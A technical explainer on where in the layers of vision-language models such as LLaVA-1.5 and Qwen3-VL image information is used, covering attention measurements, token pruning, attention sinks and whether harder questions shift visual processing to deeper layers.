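# Where in the layers of a vision-language model visual information is used, and whether the layer shifts with task complexity

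## How an image passes through a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. When a user supplies a picture and a question, the model converts the picture into a row of vectors and places it beside the words of the question. The whole row then passes through several dozen layers before the model writes the first word of its answer. Researchers want to know at which of those layers the picture affects the answer, and whether that depends on the question.

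A vision-language model shown a photograph of a street might be asked "Is there a dog?" or "Can I park here on a Sunday?" To answer the parking question, the model has to find a small sign on a pole, read it, and work out whether Sunday falls within the hours on it. The dog question might need the image only up to some middle layer, while the parking question might make the model use the image again in deeper layers. Some studies support this hypothesis, and others find that the model uses the image in the same layers whatever the question. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies count as using the image and what they count as a complex question. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, since the experiments require access to a model's internal states.

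### From pixels to image tokens

Many studies of this kind use LLaVA-1.5, partly because its design is simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder called CLIP, a separate network that other researchers had already trained to match pictures with captions, turns each patch into a vector of visual features. The encoder combines information across patches, so each vector also contains some information about the patch's surroundings.

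These vectors are not yet in a form that the language model can process. A projection converts them. In the original LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out, the projection was a single learned matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ holds the patch features, and $H_v$ holds the image tokens, which have the same length as word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network in place of $W$. Its 576 image tokens go into the language model before the question tokens.

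Some of the difficulty of the parking question arises before the language model runs. Suppose the sign takes up a fiftieth of the photograph's width. After resizing, it is about 7 pixels wide, half a patch, and the lettering is gone. The image tokens never contain that detail, so no choice of layer can recover it. In *Beyond Static Cropping*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute many confident wrong answers to this resizing, because when the visual evidence is weak, the model relies on what usually goes with the words.

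The encoder has its own layers, which often causes confusion. In research on where a model uses the image, "layer" nearly always means a layer of the language model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists 24 layers for the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and 32 for the language model in its 7B version (7 billion parameters). The language model in the 13B version has 40. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without the model's depth, since layer 20 is five-eighths of the way through the 7B version's language model but halfway through the 13B version's.

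According to their technical report (Qwen, 2025), the newer Qwen3-VL models merge each two-by-two block of patch features into one image token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. They also add features from three levels of the encoder to the image tokens at the first three layers of the language model, so new visual information still enters after layer 1. The 4B and 8B versions have 36 layers, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12B model that has no vision encoder and uses one matrix multiplication to turn raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into image tokens. Its language-model layers presumably have to do the early visual processing that an encoder does in other models, so layer numbers from LLaVA-1.5 may not apply to it.

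A few models don't use this scheme. According to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.2-Vision takes in the image through dedicated cross-attention layers instead of adding it to the token sequence.

### How tokens read one another

Each layer of the language model does two things to the row of tokens. An attention step lets every token take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token on its own. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

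$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention step and $f$ the output of the feed-forward step. Since the feed-forward step works on one token at a time, attention is the only way for visual information to leave the image tokens. And because each layer adds to what was there before, something that a token takes in at layer 5 can still be present at layer 30 without any further look at the image.

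The attention step goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. With the mask $M$ that language models use, it is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The model multiplies each token's state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and stacks the results into $Q$, $K$ and $V$. To find how much token $i$ should read from token $j$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key, so that long vectors do not produce extreme scores. The softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

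$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

These are the attention weights. Token $i$ receives the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer runs this calculation in parallel in many "heads", each with its own matrices. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, so a single input produces 1,152 sets of attention weights. Anyone describing "the attention at layer 14" therefore has to choose which heads to average or select.

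The sum in the formula runs only over $m \le i$ because of the causal mask $M$, which is zero where $j \le i$ and minus infinity where $j > i$. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so no token receives information from the tokens after it. Experimenters use the same method to cut other connections they choose.

In LLaVA-1.5 the image comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents the image tokens from receiving any information from the question. If the text before the image is also the same, the image tokens for a given photograph have the same states at all 32 layers whether the user asks about a dog or about parking. So when Zhu and colleagues write that harder questions make a model reactivate visual information at deeper layers, the difference must come from which information later tokens take from the image tokens, and at which layer.

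The model runs all of this over the entire input in one pass, called the prefill, and stores the keys and values that each layer produces. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the stored keys and values instead of recomputing the earlier tokens (*Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference*, 2026). Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, point out that the states of the image and question tokens stay fixed after the prefill. In the survey *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Ji and colleagues put 20 images in Qwen2.5-VL-72B at more than 40,000 tokens and 13 gigabytes. Because image tokens can take up so much memory, a good deal of the evidence about layers comes from engineers who wanted to know how soon they could discard them.

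The model predicts the first word of the answer from the last input token's state after the final layer. It multiplies that state by a matrix with one row for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities. The prefill alone determines a one-word answer such as "yes". In a longer answer, each generated token can attend to the stored image tokens again.

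Two recent designs limit which layers can do this reading. In most Gemma 4 models, five of every six layers use local attention, where a token reads only a window of nearby tokens, so those layers can't directly read an image further back. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, 48 of which use linear attention. These 48 layers keep a running summary of the input and produce no softmax weight for each token, so only the other 16 have attention weights in the usual sense.

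### Two routes from the image to the answer

When the image tokens come first, followed by the question and then the last token, the mask allows visual information to reach the last token by two routes. On the direct route, the last token attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, question tokens attend to the image tokens, and the last token attends to those question tokens at a later layer. In the parking example, the tokens for "park" and "Sunday" might receive information about the sign's contents at layer 12, and the last token might receive the result from them at layer 18 without attending to any image token.

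*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank et al., 2026) defines each route as a set of token pairs. Here $I$ is the set of image tokens, $T$ is the set of text tokens, and $x_n$ is the last token. The direct route consists of every pair $(x_i, x_n)$ with $x_i$ in $I$. The text-mediated route consists of pairs $(x_i, x_t)$ followed by pairs $(x_t, x_n)$, with $x_t$ in $T$. An experimenter can block or alter either set without changing the other.

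Models seem to use both the direct route and the text-mediated route. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found mainly the text-mediated route in LLaVA models, while Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B uses the direct route to name an object and the text-mediated route to judge a spatial relation. When Salazar and colleagues cut the direct route, the model used the text-mediated route instead and still answered correctly. Blocking a connection can therefore show that a model doesn't need it, but the model may still normally use it.

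On the text-mediated route, the image tokens are no longer needed once their information has moved to the question tokens, which happens at layer 12 in the example, well before the answer forms. On the direct route, they are needed until their information reaches the last token. If two tasks take different routes, the image can therefore appear to matter at different depths even when neither task involves more visual processing than the other.

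### What it means for a layer to use the image

The easiest way to measure where attention to the image is strongest is to add up the attention weights on the image tokens at each layer. Kaduri and colleagues did this for the 80-layer model InternVL2-76B as it described photographs. The share of attention going to the image was high in roughly the first five layers, dropped sharply, and rose moderately between layers 20 and 40. The tokens of the instruction "describe the image" made up less than 5% of the input tokens but received over 60% of the attention. However, some tokens, called attention sinks, receive heavy attention whatever the user asks, so a layer can show high attention to the image even when the image contributes little.

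Zhu and colleagues look instead for the layer where attention responds to the question. They run the model on the same image with and without the question, and score each layer by how much the question increases attention to the image. They call this score Visual Activation by Query (VAQ). An attention sink present in both runs cancels out. Because VAQ measures only attention, a high score does not establish that the answer would change if the model lost access to the image at that layer.

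In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) delete all the image tokens from a chosen layer onward and check whether accuracy falls. The information horizon is the earliest layer from which the tokens can be deleted without lowering accuracy. It shows only where the model stops needing access to them. A model with a horizon at layer 20 of 32 could have extracted almost all the visual information it needed by layer 10 and one more detail at layer 19.

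One can also ask where the information can be read out. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues take the last token's state at every layer and convert it to word probabilities as though that layer were the final one:

$$P^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(E\,h_N^{\ell})$$

where $E$ is the vocabulary matrix and $h_N^{\ell}$ the last token's state. This reveals when the correct answer has taken shape. On the text-mediated route, that may be many layers after anything last read the image.

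These measurements can give widely different layers for the same model. In a hypothetical 32-layer model working on the parking question, attention to the image might peak at layer 2, the question might change that attention most at layer 14, deletion might become harmless from layer 19, and "no" might become the most likely answer at layer 23. All four numbers would be correct, and a paper could report any of them as the layer where the model uses the image.

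### What makes a question complex

"Complex" is just as vague. A question can be complex because answering it requires seeing fine detail such as small print, taking several steps of search or inference, or knowing something that isn't in the image. The parking question requires a little of each, but benchmarks usually emphasize one.

Wu and colleagues judge a task's complexity by how much visual detail it requires. They class ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, as visually simple because the gist of the picture is often enough, and they class reading tasks as complex. Zhu and colleagues treat A-OKVQA, whose questions call for world knowledge and reasoning, as their hardest test. By that standard, ScienceQA should also count as hard. The two papers can therefore both report that complex tasks use deeper layers without making the same claim. They also differ on TextVQA, which Wu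 and colleagues describe as a test of visual detail and Zhu and colleagues describe as a test of both visual detail and visual search.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues varied the kind of inference a question requires. Their questions come from GQA and range from "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" to "Are there either women or men that are running?" They kept only question types on which the models' average accuracy was above 80%, and analysed only questions that the model under study answered correctly. This makes sense because an answer that was already wrong can't be damaged, but it also limits their "complex" questions to ones that a LLaVA model could answer correctly.

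The table places the main benchmarks on the three scales. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical question from each benchmark, and individual questions vary a good deal. POPE's wording comes from the template in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023).

| Benchmark | What it asks | Fine detail | Steps | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | "Is there a chair in the image?", yes or no | low | low | low |
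| GQA | Attributes, relations and comparisons of objects in photographs | low | low to high | low |
| TextVQA | Questions about text that appears in a photograph | high | medium | low |
| OCRBench | Reading text in scenes, documents and handwriting | high | low | low |
| A-OKVQA | Questions about photographs that call for world knowledge | low | medium | high |
| ScienceQA | Multiple-choice school science, some of it with pictures | low | medium | high |
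| MMMU | College-level exam questions with diagrams, charts or photographs | medium | high | high |
| WeMath | Mathematics problems with figures | medium | high | medium |
| LogicVista | Logic puzzles in pictures and diagrams | medium | high | low |
| HallusionBench | Illusions and altered images that test whether an answer follows the picture | medium | medium | often misleading |

A model may also be able to answer a benchmark question without its image. Salazar and colleagues checked for this by withholding the image. Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 100% to 24.5% on their coloured-shape recognition task, and from 97.9% to 9.6% on naming objects in photographs. Multiple-choice exam questions are riskier, because a model can sometimes pick the right option from the text alone. If a removal study includes many such questions, image tokens will seem removable at an early layer only because the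 answers never depended on them.

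## Attention weights on image tokens, layer by layer

Attention weights are the easiest of these measurements to collect, because the model already computes them and researchers don't have to alter its input or internal states. They have also produced some of the most contradictory results. *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that image tokens receive most of their attention in the early layers. *DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that text tokens attend to the image mainly in intermediate layers. *Blink* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds attention on the correct part of the image at roughly layers 12 to 26 of 32. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports that the 48 layers of Gemma-3-12B alternate between favouring images and favouring text.

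The first three studies all examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Most of it comes from which weights each group added up and which token those weights belonged to.

### FastV and the first two layers

The early-layer account goes back to *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), in which Chen, Zhao and colleagues sought to run vision-language models with less computation. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B respond to 1,000 image-text pairs from captioning, question-answering, exam and robot-planning tasks, and recorded the attention weights from each generated token. For each layer, they computed the total weight on each kind of token, averaged over heads, and the weight per token, which is that total divided by the number of tokens of that kind.

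Chen and colleagues then compared layers 1 and 2 with the other 30. In the first two layers, an image token received on average about half as much attention as a token of the system prompt, the fixed text that opens every LLaVA conversation. In the other 30 layers, it received 0.21% as much. The system prompt received 85% of all attention in those layers, although image tokens made up 64% of the input. Chen and colleagues concluded that the deeper layers use a great deal of computation on image tokens with little benefit. Their method, FastV, ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive at layer 2 and removes the lower half from all later layers. With FastV, the average score of LLaVA-1.5-7B on four benchmarks went from 69.8 to 69.7, and the estimated computation fell by about 45%.

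The image may still matter after layer 2, because half of its tokens remain through all 32 layers. When Chen and colleagues deleted 90% at the same point, the average dropped to 55.2. Most of the loss came from the two captioning benchmarks: the Nocaps score fell from 99.8 to 72.1 and the Flickr30k score from 67.9 to 43.7. The score on MMMU, the college-exam benchmark, went from 34.8 to 35. Unlike a caption, the answer to an exam question may not depend on what is in the picture.

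When half the image tokens were deleted, choosing them by attention ranking worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. A retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.4 on A-OKVQA and 70.0 on Flickr30k with the ranking, compared with 78.2 and 68.3 with random deletion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that image tokens are redundant, but weak evidence that attention picks out the important ones.

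Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather visual information into a few "anchor" tokens, which later layers use in place of the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the system prompt comes before the image, so the causal mask keeps visual information out of it and its tokens cannot be anchors in this sense. Question tokens still could be.

### Early layers or intermediate layers?

Zhang, Fang and colleagues measured the total attention weight on image tokens in four LLaVA models, averaging over all heads and over either all instruction tokens or all response tokens. Attention to the image was high in the first layers and then fell sharply, and in deep layers over 80% of attention went to instruction tokens. They infer that text tokens take in the visual information early and that later layers work from the text. But their "instruction" category includes the system prompt. If attention was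 distributed as in the FastV measurements, much of that 80% went to system prompt tokens, which had received no visual information.

Choraria and colleagues instead measured attention from the last token, on multiple-choice questions the model had answered correctly. They averaged the five most active heads in each layer and divided each image token's weight by that token's total over all layers, so that a few tokens with large weights in every layer would not dominate. They also summed the attention weights from the first answer token to the image. Both measures pointed to intermediate layers. However, their main figure leaves out layers 1 and 2, where the full version in the appendix shows activity strong enough to overshadow the rise in the middle.

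So for LLaVA-1.5-7B the two sets of measurements are compatible. Attention to the image is high at the very start, falls, and rises again in the middle, much as Kaduri and colleagues saw in InternVL2-76B. The disagreement is over whether the early attention does anything. Choraria and colleagues leave it out partly because earlier work did not find it in other vision-language models, and partly because of an experiment of their own. They ran the ordinary pretrained LLaVA-1.5-7B but let the image tokens skip the first few layers:

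| Layers skipped by the image tokens (of 32) | Score on POPE |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0 |
| First 4 | 84.4 |
| First 8 | 77.9 |
| First 12 | 56.3 |
| First 16 | 47.8 |

The model lost less than two points on POPE without the layers where attention to the image is highest. POPE asks only whether an object is present, so the loss might be larger on a task that needs finer detail. Choraria and colleagues trained models with the image tokens entering after layer 4, and these matched or beat ordinary LLaVA-1.5 on average across a broader set of benchmarks. A retrained model can adapt to the missing layers, though, so the table is better evidence about the original model.

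One result in *LLaVA-Mini* seems to contradict this. Removing all image tokens at layers 1 to 4 eliminated LLaVA-1.5's performance on GQA and on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability, while removing them at layers 29 to 32 had a minimal effect. This result is compatible with the earlier one if the tokens removed at layers 1 to 4 were also missing from all later layers, because the model would then have had almost no access to the image. The total loss would show that the model needs the image at some layer, but it would be weak evidence about layers 1 to 4 in particular.

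*Blink* also examines where in the image the attention lands. Feng and colleagues divided each image into a grid, found the region that received the most attention from the last text token, and computed its share of the total attention to the image. At about layers 12 to 26, the most attended region tended to be the correct one, and attention was more concentrated. When an image contained two relevant objects, the most attended region moved from one to the other across layers, so even for one question there may be no single layer at which the model attends to the right place.

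The *Blink* score is a share of image attention, so it can be high in a layer where the image gets hardly any attention. To test whether the attended regions were useful, Feng and colleagues copied the most attended image tokens at layer 14, 16 or 18 and inserted the copies into the sequence. This improved results on several tasks in MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning. Their finished method made small gains, raising the MME perception score from 1,506 to 1,520 and GQA accuracy from 61.93% to 61.98%.

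### One attention pattern, several peaks

A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure can change the result. Suppose someone asks a model with 32 layers and two heads per layer about a dog. The table gives the last token's attention weights at three of the layers.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A: weight on the whole image | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Head A: weight on the dog | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
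| Head B: weight on the whole image | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Head B: weight on the dog | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| **Total weight on the image, mean of heads** | **0.60** | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| **Weight on the image, strongest head** | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0.20 |
| **Weight on the dog, mean of heads** | 0.12 | **0.31** | 0.08 |
| **Dog's share of the image weight** | 20% | 69% | **80%** |

The peak would be at layer 2 by the *LLaVA-Mini* measure, at layer 14 if only the strongest heads were counted, as in *DeepInsert*, and at layer 24 by a share like the one in *Blink*. At layer 24, the model gives the image very little attention, but most of that attention goes to the dog.

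Measuring attention per token instead of in total can reverse a comparison between image and text. If the image gets 0.60 of the attention across 576 tokens and the text gets 0.40 across 60, the image receives more in total, but each text token receives on average 6.4 times as much as each image token. Dividing by the number of image tokens can't change the layer at which image attention peaks, because that number is the same at every layer.

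The Gemma result is a per-token comparison of this kind, but in an unusual setting. Wang and Li gave each model four worked examples, each with an image, question and answer, followed by a new image and question. They then compared the last token's average attention to an image token in the examples with its average attention to a text token in the examples. In Gemma-3-12B, image tokens received more attention in some layers and text tokens in others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text tokens received more in all 28 layers. The comparison leaves out the new image, so it doesn't show that Gemma's attention repeatedly returns to the image it is answering about. Some of the alternation may also come from Gemma 3's design, which, like Gemma 4's, includes many layers of local attention.

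Wang and Li's other measurements show that the layer where attention peaks depends on which token is attending, even in the same model on the same inputs. For 50 realistic questions, they marked by hand the part of each image that supported the answer. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer words inside the worked examples attended most strongly to those parts at about layers 11 to 23 of 48, with weights of 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.003 to 0.006 for other parts. The last token's attention to the examples' answers and the supporting image regions was about 0.0001 at layers 10 to 20 and rose to about 0.001 from layer 29 onward.

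### Attention sinks

Attention sinks distort all of these measures. A token's attention weights sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. Language models tend to put this weight on tokens with little meaning, such as the start-of-input marker, a comma or a line break.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that image tokens can be sinks too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain image tokens attracted heavy attention whichever word was doing the reading, whether "knife" or "cup". Most of them lay in the background. Their internal states had extremely large values in the same few dimensions as the sinks in text, which gives a way to detect them:

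$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

Here $x$ is a token's state, $D$ is the number of dimensions, and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink dimensions, which are 1415 and 2533 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The score compares the larger of the state's values in those two dimensions with the typical size of a value in the same state. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if its score is 20 or more.

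They then blocked text tokens from reading the visual sinks, and the model's performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a significant drop. The reason is that each weight multiplies a vector, and a sink's vector is short. The size of what token $i$ takes from token $j$ is

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. If a sink has a weight of 0.30 but a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.03. A relevant patch with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.10, over three times as much. When Kang and colleagues measured this quantity, the visual sinks contributed far less than other image tokens.

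Sinks can create a false peak. If 0.40 of the 0.60 at layer 2 in the dog example went to sinks, only 0.20 would be left for the rest of the image. If layer 14 had no sinks, leaving sinks out of the total would move the peak there.

A model can depend on a sink that carries little information. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of the system prompt, the Nocaps score fell to 17.5 and the model stopped producing valid answers on A-OKVQA and MMMU. Attention heads with no relevant tokens presumably need a harmless place to put their weight. The model may be able to do without the visual sinks only because the text sinks are still there.

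Kang and colleagues also moved 60% of the sinks' attention weight onto other image tokens, in heads that already attended mostly to non-sink parts of the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, rose from 50.0% to 53.7%. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce responses. Evidently many heads serve other functions, and the FastV and *LLaVA-Mini* measurements average these together with the heads that extract information from the image.

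### What later work found about FastV

Tokens other than sinks also get attention regardless of content. *Feather the Throttle* (2024) found that attention in early layers favours the bottom of the image. LLaVA's language model uses a position encoding that tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. The image tokens run row by row from the top, so the bottom rows are closest to the question. Pruning at early layers worked better when the position encoding was left out of the attention scores used to rank tokens. The advantage was smaller at layer 8 than at layer 3, probably because the ordinary ranking favours the bottom less at layer 8.

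Other tests of FastV gave similar results. Over 8,910 POPE examples, *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that FastV kept tokens near the end of the image sequence far more often than the rest. The paper suggests that random selection can beat attention-based methods because it covers the image evenly. In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025), FastV often kept the blank padding around tall and wide images and discarded patches the question was about. *STAR* (2025) reports better results from pruning at intermediate layers than after layer 2, especially when most of the tokens are removed.

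*Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how attention to image tokens changes with depth. The study used 500 pairs of GQA questions, each pair about two different objects in the same image, and examined the 128 image tokens that received the most attention at each layer. For one image, one question was about a boat and the other about the grass. At layer 0, the selected tokens were concentrated towards the end of the image sequence. At layer 7, they were still much the same for both questions. At layer 14, they were on the boat for one question and on the grass for the other, and this difference faded in later layers. Across the 1,000 questions, the middle layers generally separated the two objects best, but the best layer varied substantially from one question to the next.

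They also tested whether these attention weights identify useful image tokens. They ran LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has 32 layers, once in full to collect the weights from every layer. Then they ran it again with only 11.1% of the image tokens from the start, chosen by the weights from a single layer. Performance was generally best with weights from the middle layers, though the best layer differed between benchmarks. So FastV ranked tokens at a depth where attention reflects a patch's position more than its relevance. The test shows which layer's weights identify useful patches, but not whether the model depends on reading those patches at that layer.

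### Whether highly attended heads and tokens matter

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, directly tested the link between attention and the answer. They asked ten models from four families to name the main object in a photograph, and kept 200 photographs for which the model answered correctly. To block a head's access to the image, they replaced its image keys and values with averages. Blocking one head at a time revealed very little. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated for the blocked one.

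They therefore switched off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

The vector $x$ has one entry per head, 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off. The predicted score of the correct answer, $\hat{\pi}$, is scaled so that the actual score is 0 with every head off and 1 with every head on. Each entry of $\theta$ estimates how much one head contributes. The fit explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model.

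A head's contribution to the answer did not correlate significantly with how much it attended to the image. The heads that contributed most were generally in the middle to later layers. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer, so the peak reported in *LLaVA-Mini* probably does not mark where the model takes in the image.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure on the LLaVA models, switching off image tokens instead of heads, attention tracked contribution more closely. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's attention and its contribution had a correlation of 0.70, so attention accounts for about half of the variation in contribution. That is enough to explain why attention-based pruning often works, but many highly attended image tokens did not matter to the answer. Only some of the tokens covering the main object contributed, along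 with a few in the background, possibly because the vision encoder stores information about the whole scene in those background tokens.

Kim and colleagues also traced which text tokens received the visual information, and found that it went mainly to the last token and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping only those routes among the heads that mattered most preserved 97.7% of the score. The words of the question received almost no useful visual information. An average over all instruction tokens, as in *LLaVA-Mini*, therefore includes many tokens whose attention to the image had little effect, at least when the task is to name an object. Kim and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to reasoning or locating objects.

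### What attention weights can and cannot show

If a token's attention weight on the image is zero, it took nothing directly from the image through that head at that layer. Small weights on individual image tokens can still add up, since 576 tokens at 0.0005 each total 0.29. A large weight shows that information could have moved, and the size of the contribution, as Kang and colleagues computed it, shows how much was added to the reading token's state. Neither measure shows whether the answer depended on that information. In Wang and Li's experiments, attention within the worked examples settled on the correct evidence even when the model's final answer was wrong.

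Wang and Li tested whether the pattern of attention matters by forcing the models to spread their attention evenly over the image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at spotting the odd object out fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, about what it scored without any worked examples. They treat this as evidence for the intermediate layers in particular, but they don't describe limiting the change to those layers. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell to 0%, which suggests that the change harmed the model in some way beyond hiding where the evidence was.

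Newer models are also harder to measure this way. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) analyses text-to-image attention in a Qwen3.5 model at layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which use full attention, so its results don't cover the layers in between. Wang and Li left out LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL 3.5 because extracting the raw weights exhausted the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor. The evidence therefore comes largely from LLaVA-1.5.

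The larger gap in the evidence on complexity is that the main layer-by-layer curves in these studies average over easy and hard questions together, and the head-attribution study used only one easy task. A middle-layer peak in such an average could appear whether or not the peak shifts to deeper layers on harder questions. Detecting a shift requires questions that differ in difficulty and a measure that depends on the question itself, such as VAQ.

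## How attention changes with the question, and the case for a shift to deeper layers

*Beyond Static Cropping* (Zhu et al., February 2026) argues that the depth at which a vision-language model uses an image depends on the question. In the paper's account, a model relies on its middle layers to recognise an object. To search the image for a detail or to reason about it, the model uses the image again in deeper layers. The evidence comes from VAQ, which compares a layer's attention to the image with and without the question.

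Their question-answering method, LASER, uses VAQ to pick a layer for each question, instead of the common practice of taking the attention map from the same layer every time.

### Cropping from one fixed layer

Their main example of that practice is ViCrop, which zooms in on part of an image before the model answers. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues developed it in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) after finding that models have trouble with small details. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 39.4% on TextVQA questions whose answer took up less than 0.5% of the image, and 50.7% when the answer took up at least 5%. When they gave the model the full image plus a crop around the answer, based on human-drawn boxes, its score on the small-text questions rose to 70.0%.

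ViCrop finds the region from the model's own attention. It takes the attention from the position that predicts the first word of the answer, and divides it by the attention from the same position when the prompt is a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image":

$$A_{rel}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the question and $q'$ is the generic instruction. The division is done patch by patch, so an attention sink with the same weight under both prompts gets a value of 1. ViCrop then slides windows of several sizes over this map, crops the image to the best one, and gives the model both the crop and the original. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%. On GQA, where the relevant objects are mostly large, the score rose from 60.5% to 61.0%.

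For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues used the map from layer 14 of 32, counting from zero. Each user of the method has to choose the layer, so later papers give different ones. *ActiveScope* (2026), which proposes another cropping method, runs ViCrop at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B and layer 27 of 36 in InternVL2.5-4B. These layers gave the most accurate boxes on 50 sample images in a search that started at the middle layer.

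A well-chosen layer didn't guarantee a good result. On V\*, a test of small details in very large images, ViCrop lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 89.5% to 89.0% and InternVL2.5-4B's from 68.6% to 51.1%. *ActiveScope*, which checks whether each crop contains the object and searches again if it doesn't, scored 93.7% to 96.3% with Qwen3-VL-4B at any layer from 21 to 24.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues chose the layer for ViCrop on a small set of TextVQA samples. Zhu and colleagues count TextVQA as a test of complex visual search, so ViCrop is an exception to their claim that researchers chose the usual fixed layer on simple recognition benchmarks. The choice of layer also made little difference to LLaVA-1.5-7B's TextVQA score, which was 55.2% with layer 14 and 55.5% when Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues averaged the maps from all 32 layers. In most layers, the region containing the answer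 received more attention than an average region of the same size, even when the model answered incorrectly.

### How VAQ works

In the run without the question, LASER keeps the system prompt and the text that introduces the answer. In both runs, LASER records how much attention the last token gives to each image patch. For head $h$ of layer $\ell$, let $a^{q}$ be the weights with the question and $a^{\varnothing}$ the weights without it. LASER subtracts one from the other, sets negative differences to zero, and takes the norm of what remains:

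$$A^{con}_{\ell,h} = \max\left(0,\; a^{q}_{\ell,h} - a^{\varnothing}_{\ell,h}\right), \qquad \text{VAQ}_{\ell,h} = \sqrt{\sum_{p}\left(A^{con}_{\ell,h}[p]\right)^2}$$

where $p$ runs over the patches. Suppose the user asks whether parking is allowed, and the image has only four patches. The table gives invented weights for one head at layer 14, scaled so that each run sums to one.

| Patch | Without the question | With the question | Difference | After zeroing |
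|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky (a sink) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking sign | 0.05 | 0.17 | +0.12 | 0.12 |
| Parked car | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Road | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0 |

The head's VAQ is $\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.13$. The sky receives most of the attention in both runs but adds nothing to the score. The sign and the car gained attention from the road. Without the zeroing, the road's loss would be the largest term in the sum and would raise the score to 0.21.

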